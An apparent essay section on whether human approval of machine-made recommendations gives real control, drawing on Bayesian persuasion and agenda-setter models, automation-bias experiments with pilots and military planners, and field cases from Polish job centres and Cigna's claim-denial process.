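|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Complete | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Designed by the prosecutor | 60 | 30 | 70 |

The judge reasons correctly. Her estimates of guilt average out to the true figure, since 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and this is the only constraint that her correct reasoning places on the prosecutor. Yet she gets 70 verdicts right, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without looking at the evidence, so the whole benefit of the investigation goes to the prosecutor. The 36 suspensions among 60 benefits files in the previous section follow the same arithmetic.

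A stricter standard of proof would limit the prosecutor. If the judge convicted only at 90% certainty, he could get about three innocent people convicted along with the 30 guilty ones. Robertson shows that a prosecutor still gains when the judge is extremely averse to wrongful convictions, as long as he does not underestimate her aversion. If he designed his investigation for a 50% standard and the judge's standard was 90%, he would win no convictions.

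Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that anything a designer can achieve in this way, he can achieve by recommending an action that the other person always follows. An operator who accepts every recommendation may therefore be reasoning well and still produce the outcomes the designer wanted.

The example depends on the prosecutor fixing the investigation in advance and not hiding the result. That is a strong assumption about most human advisers, but it suits automated scoring, where somebody sets a threshold before the files arrive and the program applies it to all of them. One of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples is an agency that chooses a procedure for scoring hospitals. The assumption about the judge is less realistic. Kamenica (2019), in a review of later work, limits this kind of persuasion to people who understand how the information they receive is produced, and many operators have never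 seen the threshold behind a score.

The designer also needs a lot of information. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) examines an inexperienced prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. If the judge weighs both errors equally, that figure is compatible with anything from 20% to 70% of defendants being guilty. A vendor who sees only approval rates would have a similar problem. In an online discussion titled *Bayesian persuasion*, an economist suggests applying the model to persuasive AI, and a commenter doubts that anyone could list all the possible states of the world in most real cases. A designer is therefore unlikely to find the exact optimum. But a designer who simply wants more suspensions may only need to lower the threshold a little and watch the result.

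### How the machine may consult the person

A description of an approval step should make clear whether the person's answer can change the result. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this using oracle machines, a concept from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is an abstract computer that can pause, put a question to an outside source called an oracle, and continue with the answer. The paper treats the decision procedure as the machine and the person as the oracle. It assumes only that the developer cannot work out the person's answers in advance, not that those answers are correct or consistent.

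The important notion is a *real query*, which is a question whose possible answers lead to different sets of possible outputs. A question does not count if every answer leaves the same results open. An emergency stop does not count either, because it ends the process without any output. This gives three types of arrangement:

- In *trivial monitoring*, the machine asks no real queries, and the person can only let it finish or stop it. Mathematically, the machine computes a total function, whose result does not depend on the person.
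- In *endpoint action*, the machine asks one real query at the very end, and the person's answer is the output. This is a many-one reduction.
- In *involved interaction*, the machine asks several real queries, with no limit fixed in advance, and can use each answer to decide what to do next. This is a Turing reduction.

Their example is a route planner. It might offer the driver one route to accept or reject, or several to choose from. Or the driver might say "I want to visit my sibling" and answer the planner's questions about when to arrive, what to bring and who else is coming. The planner might then suggest taking a train or going on a different day.

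These types do not correspond exactly to the distinction between in the loop and on the loop. Chiodo and colleagues associate trivial monitoring with the human on the loop, but an officer who must approve a single proposal before anything happens has no real query to answer either. The benefits officer's choice among three actions is an endpoint action. If the system sent her only its top-ranked action, she would still be in the loop, but the arrangement would become trivial monitoring.

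The agenda-setter example shows that the classification captures whether an answer can change the output, but not how much the change is worth to the person answering. An officer who picks from 8, 9 and 10 answers a real query and still ends up with 8. An officer who can only accept or refuse a proposal answers no real query, but her veto keeps the proposer from asking for 10.

Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction. The person can correct the process before it finishes, and each question reveals something about what the machine is doing. Such interaction can also make choices manageable, because someone can answer 20 yes-or-no questions but cannot read a list of the 1,048,576 possible combinations of answers. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that long exchanges tire people, that many small questions may hardly affect the result, and that failures become harder to trace to a particular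 answer. Another difficulty is that the machine usually chooses the questions. If the benefits system's five questions to the officer cover the size of the claimant's income but not where it came from, the arrears do not come up.

It is also hard to verify which type an arrangement belongs to. An inspector can easily confirm that a person is present, but must analyze the whole procedure to confirm that the person's answers matter, since a machine could ask a sensible question and then ignore or even reverse the answer. Looking at one question at a time can also mislead. Chiodo and colleagues give the example of a machine that tries to guess the sum of two unknown whole numbers. Learning that the first number is even rules out no possible sum, so an inspector who saw only that question would conclude that it was pointless. But if the second number also turns out to be even, the two answers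 together rule out every odd sum.

### Shared goals, second opinions and repeated dealings

These results depend on assumptions that may not hold in a given office, most importantly that the proposer and the operator want different things. If the proposer also wants 4, the officer gets 4 and loses nothing by being unable to amend, but if the proposer wants 6, she gets 6 instead. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the right to overrule has no value when interests coincide completely. So an operator can have very little control and no cause for complaint. But she cannot tell from the system's proposals alone how well its choices serve her interests. She has to check some files, and a run of good results gives her less reason to keep checking.

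Access to independent information helps, although a designer who expects a weak check may be able to offset it. Suppose the judge has a test of her own that clears half of the innocent people she applies it to and never clears a guilty one. If the prosecutor does not know about it, the test clears 15 of the 60 defendants he has marked, and she convicts the other 45. If he does know, he can run a looser investigation that marks 60 innocent people instead of 30. Her test then clears 30 of them, and she is back to 60 convictions, half of them wrong. If her test clears three-quarters of the innocent, he cannot get back to 60, because she convicts only about 48 people even if he marks everybody.

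Rival proposers would help more. If two systems each propose an action and the officer picks the one she prefers, each has a reason to propose something closer to 4 than the other does, and competition can bring the result to 4. Romer and Rosenthal raise the possibility of competition for the agenda setter's position but leave open whether it would remove all of the setter's power. Two products built on the same language model may propose the same thing, which would leave little or no competition.

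Adding reviewers is different from adding proposers, and it can reduce scrutiny. Aghion and Tirole consider several superiors who share the benefit of a good decision. Each has less reason to investigate, because the others might do it. Total checking falls if additional checking gets moderately harder the more one person does, but may increase if the difficulty rises so steeply that one person could never do much alone. Requiring two signatures on each benefits file could therefore result in less scrutiny than requiring one.

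Romer and Rosenthal also model a single vote, but an officer may see 60 new files every week. She could refuse every 8 for a month in the hope of being offered 5. Aghion and Tirole describe how a patient superior can build a reputation for stepping in only when the stakes are high, which lets subordinates handle the rest. Both strategies work only if the proposer reacts. If nobody updates the software, it will propose 8 again next month, and her refusals will only have left files at 0. If the vendor does use her decisions to improve the product, her refusals will affect later proposals, but her approvals will also reveal the most severe action she is willing to accept.

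### Whether software can be a proposer

The agenda-setter model does not require bad faith, so it can apply to a scoring program that may have no aims at all, as well as to a prosecutor or an official who wants a bigger budget. Romer and Rosenthal point out that a school superintendent may sincerely believe that more spending is good for the community. The officer ends up at 8 because the proposals lean towards severity and she can't substitute her own, whatever the reason for the lean.

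The lean may come from a deployer that wants to recover more money, or from a vendor that wants a product whose recommendations operators rarely reject. It may also come from training that the deployer cannot undo, as in Park's account of the behavioural feasible set, or from a badly chosen score that serves nobody's interests. The designers are the more natural counterpart to the prosecutor, because they choose how the system sorts files before any file exists.

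It matters a great deal whether the lean adapts to the operator. Suppose a developer tunes the benefits system to maximise the money recovered through approved actions. The tuning process tries milder and harsher proposals, officers approve 7 and refuse 9, and the proposals settle near 8. This can happen without the program or the developer intending to exploit anyone's fallback, because selection by results and a person who can only accept or refuse are enough to produce it. If the system instead overreacts to arrears because of an old programming mistake, the mistake stays the same. An officer who has noticed it can correct for it in every file, and her checks will not lose their effect over time. It is therefore reasonable to call a system without aims a "proposer" when a person or an automatic process adjusts its proposals according to what operators approve, but otherwise the system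 is closer to a faulty instrument.

### When leaving the framing to others helps

An operator can lose control and still be better off. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior who keeps the right to overrule never does worse with a subordinate who looks for information than without one. If the subordinate finds nothing, the superior relies on what she finds out herself, as she would without him. If only the subordinate is informed, she gets his favourite project instead of no project.

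Giving up even the right to overrule can make sense, but under stricter conditions. If the subordinate's choice is final, his information helps the superior only when α is greater than E, meaning that the average share of the best project's value she gets from his favourite must exceed her own chance of finding the best one. Suppose again that the system's preferred action is worth 80% of the best one. A new officer who would find the best action in 30% of files gains from leaving the files to the system, but an experienced officer who would find it in 90% does not. Aghion and Tirole therefore expect organisations to delegate decisions that matter little to the superior, that she can trust the subordinate with, or that lie outside her experience, and to leave her the ones she knows well.

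Romer and Rosenthal note that having a single agenda setter also reduces the effort of deciding and always produces a decision, while open competition between proposals can cycle through the same options without settling on one, with a majority preferring each option to the one before.

The right to refuse guarantees only that the operator will be no worse off, by her own standards, than if she had refused. When she accepts 8, she is exactly as well off as she would have been at 0. Similarly, the judge gets 70 verdicts right with or without the prosecutor's work. Whether the operator does any better depends on how far the proposer shares her aims and on what she can do instead of accepting.

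The guarantee is also only as good as the fallback. In Romer and Rosenthal's referendums, the law fixes the fallback and the official cannot change it. In an office, the deployer often decides both what the system proposes and what happens after a refusal. A deployer that wanted more suspensions could keep the officer's right to refuse but close every refused file without further inquiry, or count refusals against her in her annual review.

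## What experiments show about people choosing among machine-made options

Real operators get tired, take shortcuts and trust some sources more than others, unlike the perfect reasoners in the economic models. Experiments can show how much these differences matter, because a researcher can give similar people the same problem, change only what the machine shows them, and compare their decisions.

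Most of this research concerns automation bias, which includes following a system's suggestions despite contrary evidence and missing what the system does not flag. The benefits officer would show this bias if she suspended a payment even though the payslips in front of her explained the arrears, or if she overlooked an underpayment because the system had marked only overpayments.

A machine may be right, so agreeing with it is not evidence of bias. To find bias, an experimenter needs a comparison group that gets no suggestion and an independent standard for the better answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal paper on the European Union's AI regulation, points out that this standard is often missing. In hiring, for example, a system's supplier and the employer using it may disagree about what outcome is fair, so it is hard to tell whether a recruiter who follows the system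 has made a mistake. Route planning is easier to study because fuel, flying time and distance from a storm provide at least a partial standard.

### Thirty pilots and four storms

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots what an aircraft should do when it met bad weather shortly after take-off. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. The researchers randomly assigned ten of them to each of three planning tools.

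- With the *sketching* tool, the pilot drew a route on a map by clicking on navigation points. The computer filled in the fuel, arrival time and recommended altitudes.
- The *on-request* tool added a search function. The pilot could set limits on turbulence and rain, and the computer would find the shortest route within them.
- The *automatic* tool had both of these functions, but also showed a suggested route as soon as the case opened.

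The instructions for the automatic tool allowed pilots to accept its suggestion, keep the original route or plan their own. All three groups could open the same weather maps. The pilots therefore had much more freedom than the officer in the agenda-setter model, who can only accept or refuse.

| Flight | What the table counts | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Took the computer's route, which was reasonable | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
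| 2 | Did not take the efficient northern route | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 3 | Took the computer's poor eastern route | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 4 | Took a northern route like the computer's, one of two sensible choices | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, was the hardest. Thunderstorms covered a large area, and the automatic tool suggested an eastern route between two severe storm cells. The cells might grow and merge, so a western route was better, but the program did not account for that risk because it treated the forecast as certain. One pilot in ten took the eastern route with the sketching tool, three in ten with the on-request tool and four in ten with the automatic tool.

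The suggestion also depended on the program's default setting, which was to look for a route with no turbulence and no rain. If a pilot allowed light turbulence and light rain, the program suggested the western route instead. The designers' choice of default had therefore determined the suggested direction before any pilot saw the case. Pilots with the automatic tool could change the setting, but first had to realise it was worth changing.

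### How careful pilots chose the poor route

Layton and colleagues reject the explanation that these pilots trusted the computer and stopped thinking. On the third flight, nine of the ten pilots with the automatic tool worked out more than one kind of route in detail, compared with five of the sketchers and three of the on-request group. Yet the pilots with the automatic tool also chose the poor route most often.

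The researchers had asked the pilots to think aloud, which helps to explain this. One pilot compared the suggested eastern route with the original one before he looked at any weather information. He then drew a western route, but rejected it when he saw a forecast of moderate turbulence over its last third. That left the eastern route, so he took it. He told the researchers afterwards that he preferred the western one.

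Several pilots with the automatic tool rejected the alternative because of a single fault, then accepted the computer's route without testing it as strictly. They treated its suggestion as the plan to use unless they found something better. In the benefits office, the officer might see "suspend the payment" at the top of the list, think of telephoning the claimant instead, remember that he didn't answer last time, and go back to suspension without asking what was wrong with it.

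The first flight shows how a tool can direct attention even when its suggestion is sound. All 30 pilots went north around the storm, and none of their routes was unreasonable. Of the 20 pilots who could get a computer-made route, 18 took exactly the one the computer found, compared with two of the ten sketchers. Six sketchers stayed further from the storm. If the tools had no effect, differences this large would occur by chance less than 0.4% of the time.

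Layton and colleagues trace the difference to one point on the map. Pilots sketching a northern route had to zoom in on a fork where one leg stayed well clear of the forecast storm and the other turned towards the destination, passing close to the storm. At that scale they could see how narrow the margin was, and they had to choose a leg. Those who stayed further north wondered aloud whether the storm might move. Almost all the other pilots looked at a finished route on the national map and thought it looked fine. They could have examined the same fork, but their task gave them no reason to.

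The researchers had not predicted that the sketchers would take a wider path on this flight. They had expected automatic suggestions to make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but had not noticed that this applied to the flight. They conclude that designers cannot rely on general predictions about a tool and need to work through specific cases. A deployer who judges the benefits system from a description of its screens could make the same mistake.

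### Separating the recommendation from the facts

A person who receives a machine's recommendation often receives new information at the same time, and either could change her mind. The pilot study separates the two effects fairly well because all three groups had access to the same maps, forecasts and fuel estimates. The differences in their choices must therefore come from the suggested route or from the work of drawing one.

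The suggestion changed what available information the pilots looked at, as well as which route they chose. On the first flight, all ten sketchers displayed the network of air routes, compared with nine pilots in the on-request group and five in the automatic group.

On the second flight, however, the computer's search helped. The storm looked smaller to the south, which made a southern route seem attractive, but that route had strong headwinds that some sketchers missed. Four sketchers went south, and three sketchers never opened the wind map. The southern routes used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer than the northern one. Nine of the ten pilots in the on-request group and all ten in the automatic group went north. The differences between the groups were statistically significant.

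Pilots working alone sometimes chose poor routes on the third flight too. One pilot sketching his own route built the poor eastern one himself. He chose each leg to avoid the nearest bad weather and never compared the whole route with a western one. Another flew east around the entire storm, which took 24% more fuel than the better western route. Layton and colleagues therefore reject the simple advice to limit automation so that people stay involved.

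Whether automatic suggestions are worth having depends on how often they are poor and how bad the resulting mistakes are. Suppose 98 of every 100 flights resembled the second one and two resembled the third. If pilots behaved as they did in the experiment, about 39 sketchers would waste some fuel and a few minutes, while nobody with the automatic tool would. But the automatic tool would raise the expected number of pilots who flew between the two storms from 0.2 to 0.8. The tool would look clearly better on average fuel and time, but an airline might still decide the extra risk was too high.

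### How much weight the pilot study can bear

The choice of the poor eastern route is the study's most useful result here, but also one of its least certain. Layton and colleagues report no significance test for it. One of ten pilots chose the route in one group, and four of ten in the other. If the tools made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 30% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples. *An empirical evaluation of graphical interfaces to support flight planning*, a related report, describes the result as one design leading four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan, which is correct but rests on a difference of three pilots.

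The researchers also chose the third flight because they knew the automatic suggestion would be poor. The 40% figure therefore estimates what happens once a bad suggestion appears, and does not measure how often pilots with such a tool would go wrong overall. All the participants were male volunteers who saw the four cases in the same order, and none was in a real aircraft.

The researchers then repeated the same experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and amend routes from the ground, and described it in a companion report with nearly the same title, *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*. Smith et al. (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, draw on both experiments and conclude that a poor recommendation early in the process can strongly push people towards a poor decision. The effect is therefore less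 likely to be peculiar to pilots, although the same group of researchers ran both experiments with the same planning tools.

The clearest finding is that the tool changed what people examined and chose. The evidence that it made them choose dangerous plans is much weaker. The study is also more than 30 years old. A modern program might produce poor routes less often, but the experiment gives no reason to think that pilots would be better at recognising the poor routes it still produced.

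### When the machine leaves something out

The pilots could at least see the poor route on the screen. The benefits officer has a harder problem because her list leaves out telephoning the claimant. In *Weasel*, Hayes, Larson and Ravinder tested what experienced people do with an incomplete list.

Weasel is a program that helps military analysts work out what an enemy might do. It takes information about the terrain, the enemy's units and the enemy's likely rules of behaviour, then lists every arrangement of forces that fits. Human analysts tend to miss some possibilities because going through all the combinations while remembering every constraint is difficult. They can also become attached to an assumption and forget to question it when the situation changes.

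The experiment had 18 participants from the US Air Force and Army. Five counted as experts, with at least six years of military experience, and the other 13 as intermediates. Each participant worked through three scenarios and used a different method for each:

- write a list of enemy plans by hand, then choose between that list and Weasel's;
- write a list by hand, then revise it after seeing Weasel's;
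- see Weasel's list first, then write one.

Two evaluators with Army experience scored the lists from 1 to 10, and their scores agreed closely. In one scenario, Weasel produced four plans but left out every plan in which the enemy defended all the possible approaches. The evaluators gave this list a very poor score.

Across the three scenarios, participants made better lists with Weasel than without it. The improvement came from the intermediates, who did clearly worse than the experts by hand. With Weasel, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The experts' scores did not change significantly. Average quality did not fall even in the scenario with the incomplete list.

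This is good evidence that a machine-made list can help less experienced people. But some participants copied the omission, which only one participant, an intermediate, made when working by hand. Hayes and colleagues give the number who copied it as three in one sentence but imply five in the next, and say that three of the five were experts. They do not explain the discrepancy, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

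A planner can produce a set of plans that scores better on average and still miss the one that the enemy will use. This omission matters most when the enemy uses the missing plan and commanders have prepared only for those on the list. Similarly, a benefits system could raise the average by improving most of an office's decisions, but make officers forget to telephone claimants with arrears. The claimants who needed the call would be worse off.

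Hayes and colleagues suggest that an incomplete list may be less dangerous than a single risky recommendation like the eastern route. That seems plausible for trained planners, who know from their own work that an enemy may defend every approach. It is less convincing for a new officer who has only ever chosen from the system's list. The comparison is also indirect, because the two experiments used different tasks, participants and measures of quality. In addition, the planning experiment included only one incomplete list.

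### When the AI decides which actions are allowed

The pilots and planners were free to ignore the machine. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) found that people made better decisions without that freedom.

Straitouri and colleagues wanted to achieve *complementarity*, where a person and a machine together do better than either does alone. Designers usually pursue this by helping the person judge when to rely on the machine, which some pilots failed to do on the third flight. Straitouri's team instead let an AI narrow down the possible actions, and the person must choose one of those that remain.

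In the study, 1,600 people recruited online each played ten rounds of a game about a forest fire. The forest is a grid of 100 tiles. At each step the player extinguishes one burning tile, while the other burning tiles may set fire to their neighbours. A burning tile burns out after three steps unless the player extinguishes it. The player's score is the number of healthy tiles left when the fire ends.

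Before each move, an AI trained on the game rates every burning tile according to how useful it would be to extinguish it. The program rescales the ratings so that the best tile has a rating of 1 and the worst has 0. It always allows the best tile, and allows any other tile whose rating q satisfies

q + W ≥ 1 − ε

Here ε is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much choice the player gets, and W is a small random bonus. Suppose four tiles have ratings of 1, 0.95, 0.88 and 0. If ε is 0.10, a tile needs 0.90, so the player can choose between the first two. The third tile becomes available only if the bonus is at least 0.02, which happens about one time in 22 with the study's settings. If ε is 0.15, the player can always choose among the first three. The player can choose any burning tile when ε is 1 and usually has just one option when ε is 0.

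The random bonus makes the probability of each possible list change smoothly with ε, whereas without it a tiny change in ε could suddenly add or remove a tile. Results at one value of ε therefore also give information about nearby values. The researchers proved this and used it to design an algorithm that searches for the best ε. The algorithm tries the midpoints of several ranges, discards the ranges with clearly worse results, splits each remaining range in half and repeats.

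Players did best when ε was around 0.1, which left them few actions to choose from. They did 29.65% better than people who could choose any burning tile, and 2.31% better than the AI playing alone. The improvement over the AI was small but statistically significant, which shows that people choosing from a machine-made list can still add something the AI lacks.

Most of the gain still came from the AI. The researchers measured performance by how many tiles caught fire, giving slightly less weight to later losses. If unrestricted players lost 40 tiles on average, the reported percentages would mean that the AI alone lost about 28.8 and players with the restricted list lost about 28.1. The AI alone would therefore have achieved about 94% of the improvement seen with the restricted list.

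### Why a better score is not more control

Having fewer choices improved people's results in the fire game, but several features of the design suggest that they also had less control.

The search for the best ε selects the setting with the highest score, which can be either extreme, and does not require any minimum amount of choice. This is why Straitouri and colleagues can say that, by design, the combined result should be at least as good as the person's or the AI's alone. If the players had added nothing, the algorithm could have chosen ε = 0 and given them one tile to click. A deployer that used the same method in the benefits office could truthfully promise good results on its chosen measure, but not that the officer would have any real choice.

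Everyone in the game also had the same goal of saving trees, whereas the pilots disagreed on their fourth flight about what mattered. Going north around the storm saved about three minutes and a little fuel, but the storm was drifting north. Ten of the 30 pilots accepted the longer southern route for a wider margin. Layton and colleagues saw no objective way to say who was right. If an AI had rated the routes by fuel and time, it could have barred the southern one. The records would then have shown an improvement whenever a pilot would have gone south, even though the pilots had lost the power to decide how much safety was worth.

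The restriction may also prevent people from using the knowledge that makes them useful. Straitouri and colleagues give the example of a doctor who has talked to a patient and knows things that are hard to record as data. The AI would draw up the list of permitted treatments without that knowledge, so the doctor could use it only to choose among those treatments.

Unlike the officer's screen, the game kept the barred tiles visible in a faded form, so players could see what the AI had excluded, although they could do nothing about it. An officer who saw "telephone the claimant" greyed out would at least know that the action existed and could ask why she wasn't allowed to take it.

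Straitouri and colleagues describe the task as a toy game and say that high-stakes uses would need further work on safety and fairness. They used the same value of ε in every situation, although the AI may be much more reliable in some than in others. The experiment shows that a restricted choice can improve performance when the goal is clear and easy to measure, but not that it would do so when part of the operator's job is to decide the goal.

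### Asking the operator to judge first

Some designs are meant to give part of the framing back to the operator. One of the simplest makes her commit to an answer before she sees the machine's. This is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which covers any feature that makes people think before they accept a suggestion. The benefits officer would read the file and write down what she would do, and only then see the three actions. If she had written "telephone the employer", she would notice that the system had not offered it.

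The evidence for this approach is mixed. Hayes and colleagues report that in the earlier work on flight planning, people seemed less likely to follow a flawed suggestion if they had explored the problem themselves first, but they did not find the same effect with Weasel. Of the five planners who repeated Weasel's omission, four had already written their own list.

That comparison shows that judging first is not enough, but it cannot show that judging first is useless. If only one participant made the omission by hand, most of those four must have written down at least one of the missing plans and then dropped it after seeing Weasel's list. But two of the three methods began with a handwritten list, so we would expect three or four of the five to have started that way even if the order made no difference.

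The design also takes time. If writing a first answer took five minutes a file, the officer would need five more hours for her 60 files. The design would also affect only the options and their order. She would still be judging files that the system had selected, without knowing what the risk score measured.

### Letting the operator propose

In a more ambitious design, the operator proposes options and the machine evaluates them. The computer scientist Tim Miller uses the term *evaluative AI* for systems that give evidence for and against the options a person is considering, instead of recommending one. In the benefits office, the officer might enter "telephone the employer", and the system would show how often such calls had settled similar cases and how long they took.

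The pilots' sketching tool was an early and limited version of this idea. The pilot proposed a route, and the computer reported how much fuel and time it would take. The computer gave no reasons for or against the route, so the results are only indirect evidence of the benefits and drawbacks such a design might have. The sketchers were more likely to think about uncertainty on the first flight, and only one of them chose the poor route on the third. But four of them missed the efficient route on the second flight, and two made six attempts each at drawing a route on the third. An operator who must produce every option herself can overlook good ones and needs more time.

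Designers can also let the operator set the rules the machine uses to look for options. Weasel's users could switch some assumptions on and off, such as whether the enemy would cover every approach, and see how the list of options changed. They could read the program's fixed rules but not alter them, because the designers regarded these as definitions or as manoeuvres an enemy could not easily change. Hayes and colleagues did not test whether seeing the fixed rules helped users recognise the program's limits.

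The pilots' on-request tool gave them similar control over the search, but such control helps only if the operator questions the first result. Some pilots used it well. On the third flight, one asked for a route with no turbulence or rain and received the poor eastern one. He then studied the weather, drew two western routes himself and chose one of them. But the group as a whole explored less on that flight than either of the others, and three of the ten took the eastern route.

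Layton and colleagues recommend that the computer show the best route of each kind, for example one north of the storm and one south of it. The pilot would then have to compare them and might look more closely at the weather around both. The researchers also suggest a warning when a route passes too close to a developing storm. A warning would have helped on the third flight, but designers have to foresee a problem to add a warning for it, and the program made its poor suggestion because its designers had not made it account for uncertainty in the forecast.

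They add that people may fixate on the alternatives the computer shows and miss a better one outside the set. They did not test showing one route of each kind. Weasel showed its users several plans at once, and some users still left out the plans missing from its list.

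## Approval and veto in practice

The pilots and planners in the experiments had no backlog to clear and no supervisor asking them to justify disagreeing with the computer. Operators at work often face both pressures. Field cases show how these pressures affect the right to refuse, but they rarely include a comparison group or an independent standard for judging which decision was better.

### Profiles in Polish job centres

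Between 2014 and 2019, job centres in Poland sorted every unemployed person into one of three profiles, which determined what help the person could apply for. People in the first profile, whom the system rated as most employable, could mainly get job placement. Those in the second could apply for the widest range of help, including training and subsidised work. People in the third could not apply for the ordinary programmes, and job centres rarely ran the special ones open to them. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, around 30% of the unemployed were in this group.

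A counsellor interviewed each person and entered the answers, and the software calculated a score. The Ministry of Labour kept the scoring secret until a leak and a lawsuit exposed it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* describes 24 questions, eight of which the software answered from registration data. Each answer scored between 0 and 8 points. A total above 22 put a person in the second profile, and a total above 59 put them in the third. Someone who had registered mainly to get health insurance received 4 points, someone who thought the job centre should find them work received 7, and being a woman added 1.

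The ministry had also adjusted the formula so that about 60% of people would be assigned to the second profile and 20% to each of the others, partly for economic reasons. Whether someone was offered a wide choice of help or almost none therefore depended on spending plans as well as their circumstances.

The counsellor had the final say and could change the profile. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, cites ministry figures showing that 49.3% of counsellors had done this at least once, but that they changed only 0.58% of all profiles. At that rate, a counsellor with the average caseload of 234 people would change one or two of their profiles. Other research reports only that the share stayed below 4%, so it may have been higher than 0.58% in some years.

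Disagreeing took more effort than agreeing. A counsellor who changed a profile had to type a justification and saw a warning that the software recorded every change, while accepting the profile required no explanation. The benefits office that demands written reasons only for refusals puts the same burden on its officer. AlgorithmWatch reports that counsellors mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

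The interviews were short. In one understaffed office, which saw 60 to 70 people a day, they took about seven minutes. The national average was 5.2 minutes in December 2014, and 69% of interviews in 2015 took four minutes or less. Four minutes allows 15 seconds for each of the 16 questions the counsellor had to ask, with no time left to think about the result.

### Influence that the override rate misses

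The counsellors still had some influence over the profiles, mostly before the approval step. One question, about what made it difficult for the person to take up work, had 22 possible answers. These did not include homelessness or a criminal record, although clients often mentioned both.

Counsellors told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska how they coped with this. One ticked "too much competition" when a homeless client's only problem seemed to be the lack of an address, and "lack of job-seeking skills and self-presentation" when the problem was hygiene. Others kept asking questions until they found a difficulty on the list, or made sure the person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. Counsellors also had to decide how to record conditional answers, such as when someone said they would commute three hours a day if the pay were good enough.

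None of these judgements counts as an override, so the 0.58% figure understates the counsellors' influence. Their influence was awkward, however, because they could record a client's homelessness only under another answer, such as competition. Clients could not correct the record either, because the ministry advised counsellors to keep the list of answers hidden and the law gave no right to appeal the profile.

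A low override rate could also mean that the counsellors agreed with the software. General agreement seems unlikely, since an official evaluation found that 44% of job centres considered profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed, although individual counsellors' views may differ from those of their job centres. AlgorithmWatch describes many areas where the computer effectively decided and others where its result was only one part of a broader assessment. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) attributes such differences in practice to policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology, and argues that earlier research concentrated too much on the limits of human thinking.

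The ministry defended the system as objective and justified its secrecy by warning that people would lie to get a better profile. The national audit office found profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament, not the government, should have specified what data the system could use, and the government then abolished the system. The ruling therefore did not depend on whether counsellors had real power to change a profile.

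### Denials in batches of fifty

Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, checks claims for certain cheap tests and treatments through a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The company keeps a list of the diagnoses for which it considers each procedure necessary. Software compares each claim with the list, pays those that match and sends the rest to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so the medical director is a human in the loop.

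According to internal documents obtained by the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors did not open patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said 50 denials took about ten seconds.

At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials amount to about 100 hours of work for all the doctors together. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, which would have taken her about 40 hours at that speed. Cigna's internal dashboards from that time listed four minutes for a prior authorisation, in which the insurer decides whether to cover a treatment before the patient has it. At that pace, 121,000 claims would take more than 8,000 hours. The four-minute figure comes from a later ProPublica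 report republished by PNHP, an American doctors' organisation, and some medical directors reportedly complained that four minutes was too short.

The list determined most of the result before a doctor saw anything. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. At the time, it was paying every claim for the test without review. An internal presentation estimated that listing the test would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million. Cigna added it. A medical director could in principle have approved any of these claims, but the evidence for doing so would usually have been in the patient's file, which the former employees said nobody opened.

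Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because he had no previously documented deficiency. An independent reviewer overruled the company seven months after the test. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. If that estimate was right, about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials went unchallenged. Many of those may have been correct, but the appeals process would not show which ones.

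### What Cigna disputes

Cigna says that PxDx applies to about 50 low-cost procedures, that patients have already received the treatment, and that their doctors can resubmit a claim with a corrected diagnosis code. The company automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through the process, and the denials make up less than 1% of all its claims. It also says that medical directors review claims whose codes do not match. According to a company statement in Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, each of these claims gets individual review, and no more than 50 go to a doctor at a time.

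These figures are compatible with ProPublica's. The 94% measures how the software sorts claims, not how often a medical director rejects a proposed denial. Neither Cigna nor ProPublica has published that rate. Both accounts describe batches of 50 but differ on what the doctor does with a batch. Cigna's statement does not give the time spent on each claim.

Cigna also says that the process is simple sorting technology, and in its reply to a lawsuit Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The distinction matters little for control, because if a clerk sorted the claims using a printed list of approved diagnoses, a doctor who signed the clerk's pile without opening a file would have no more control than with PxDx.

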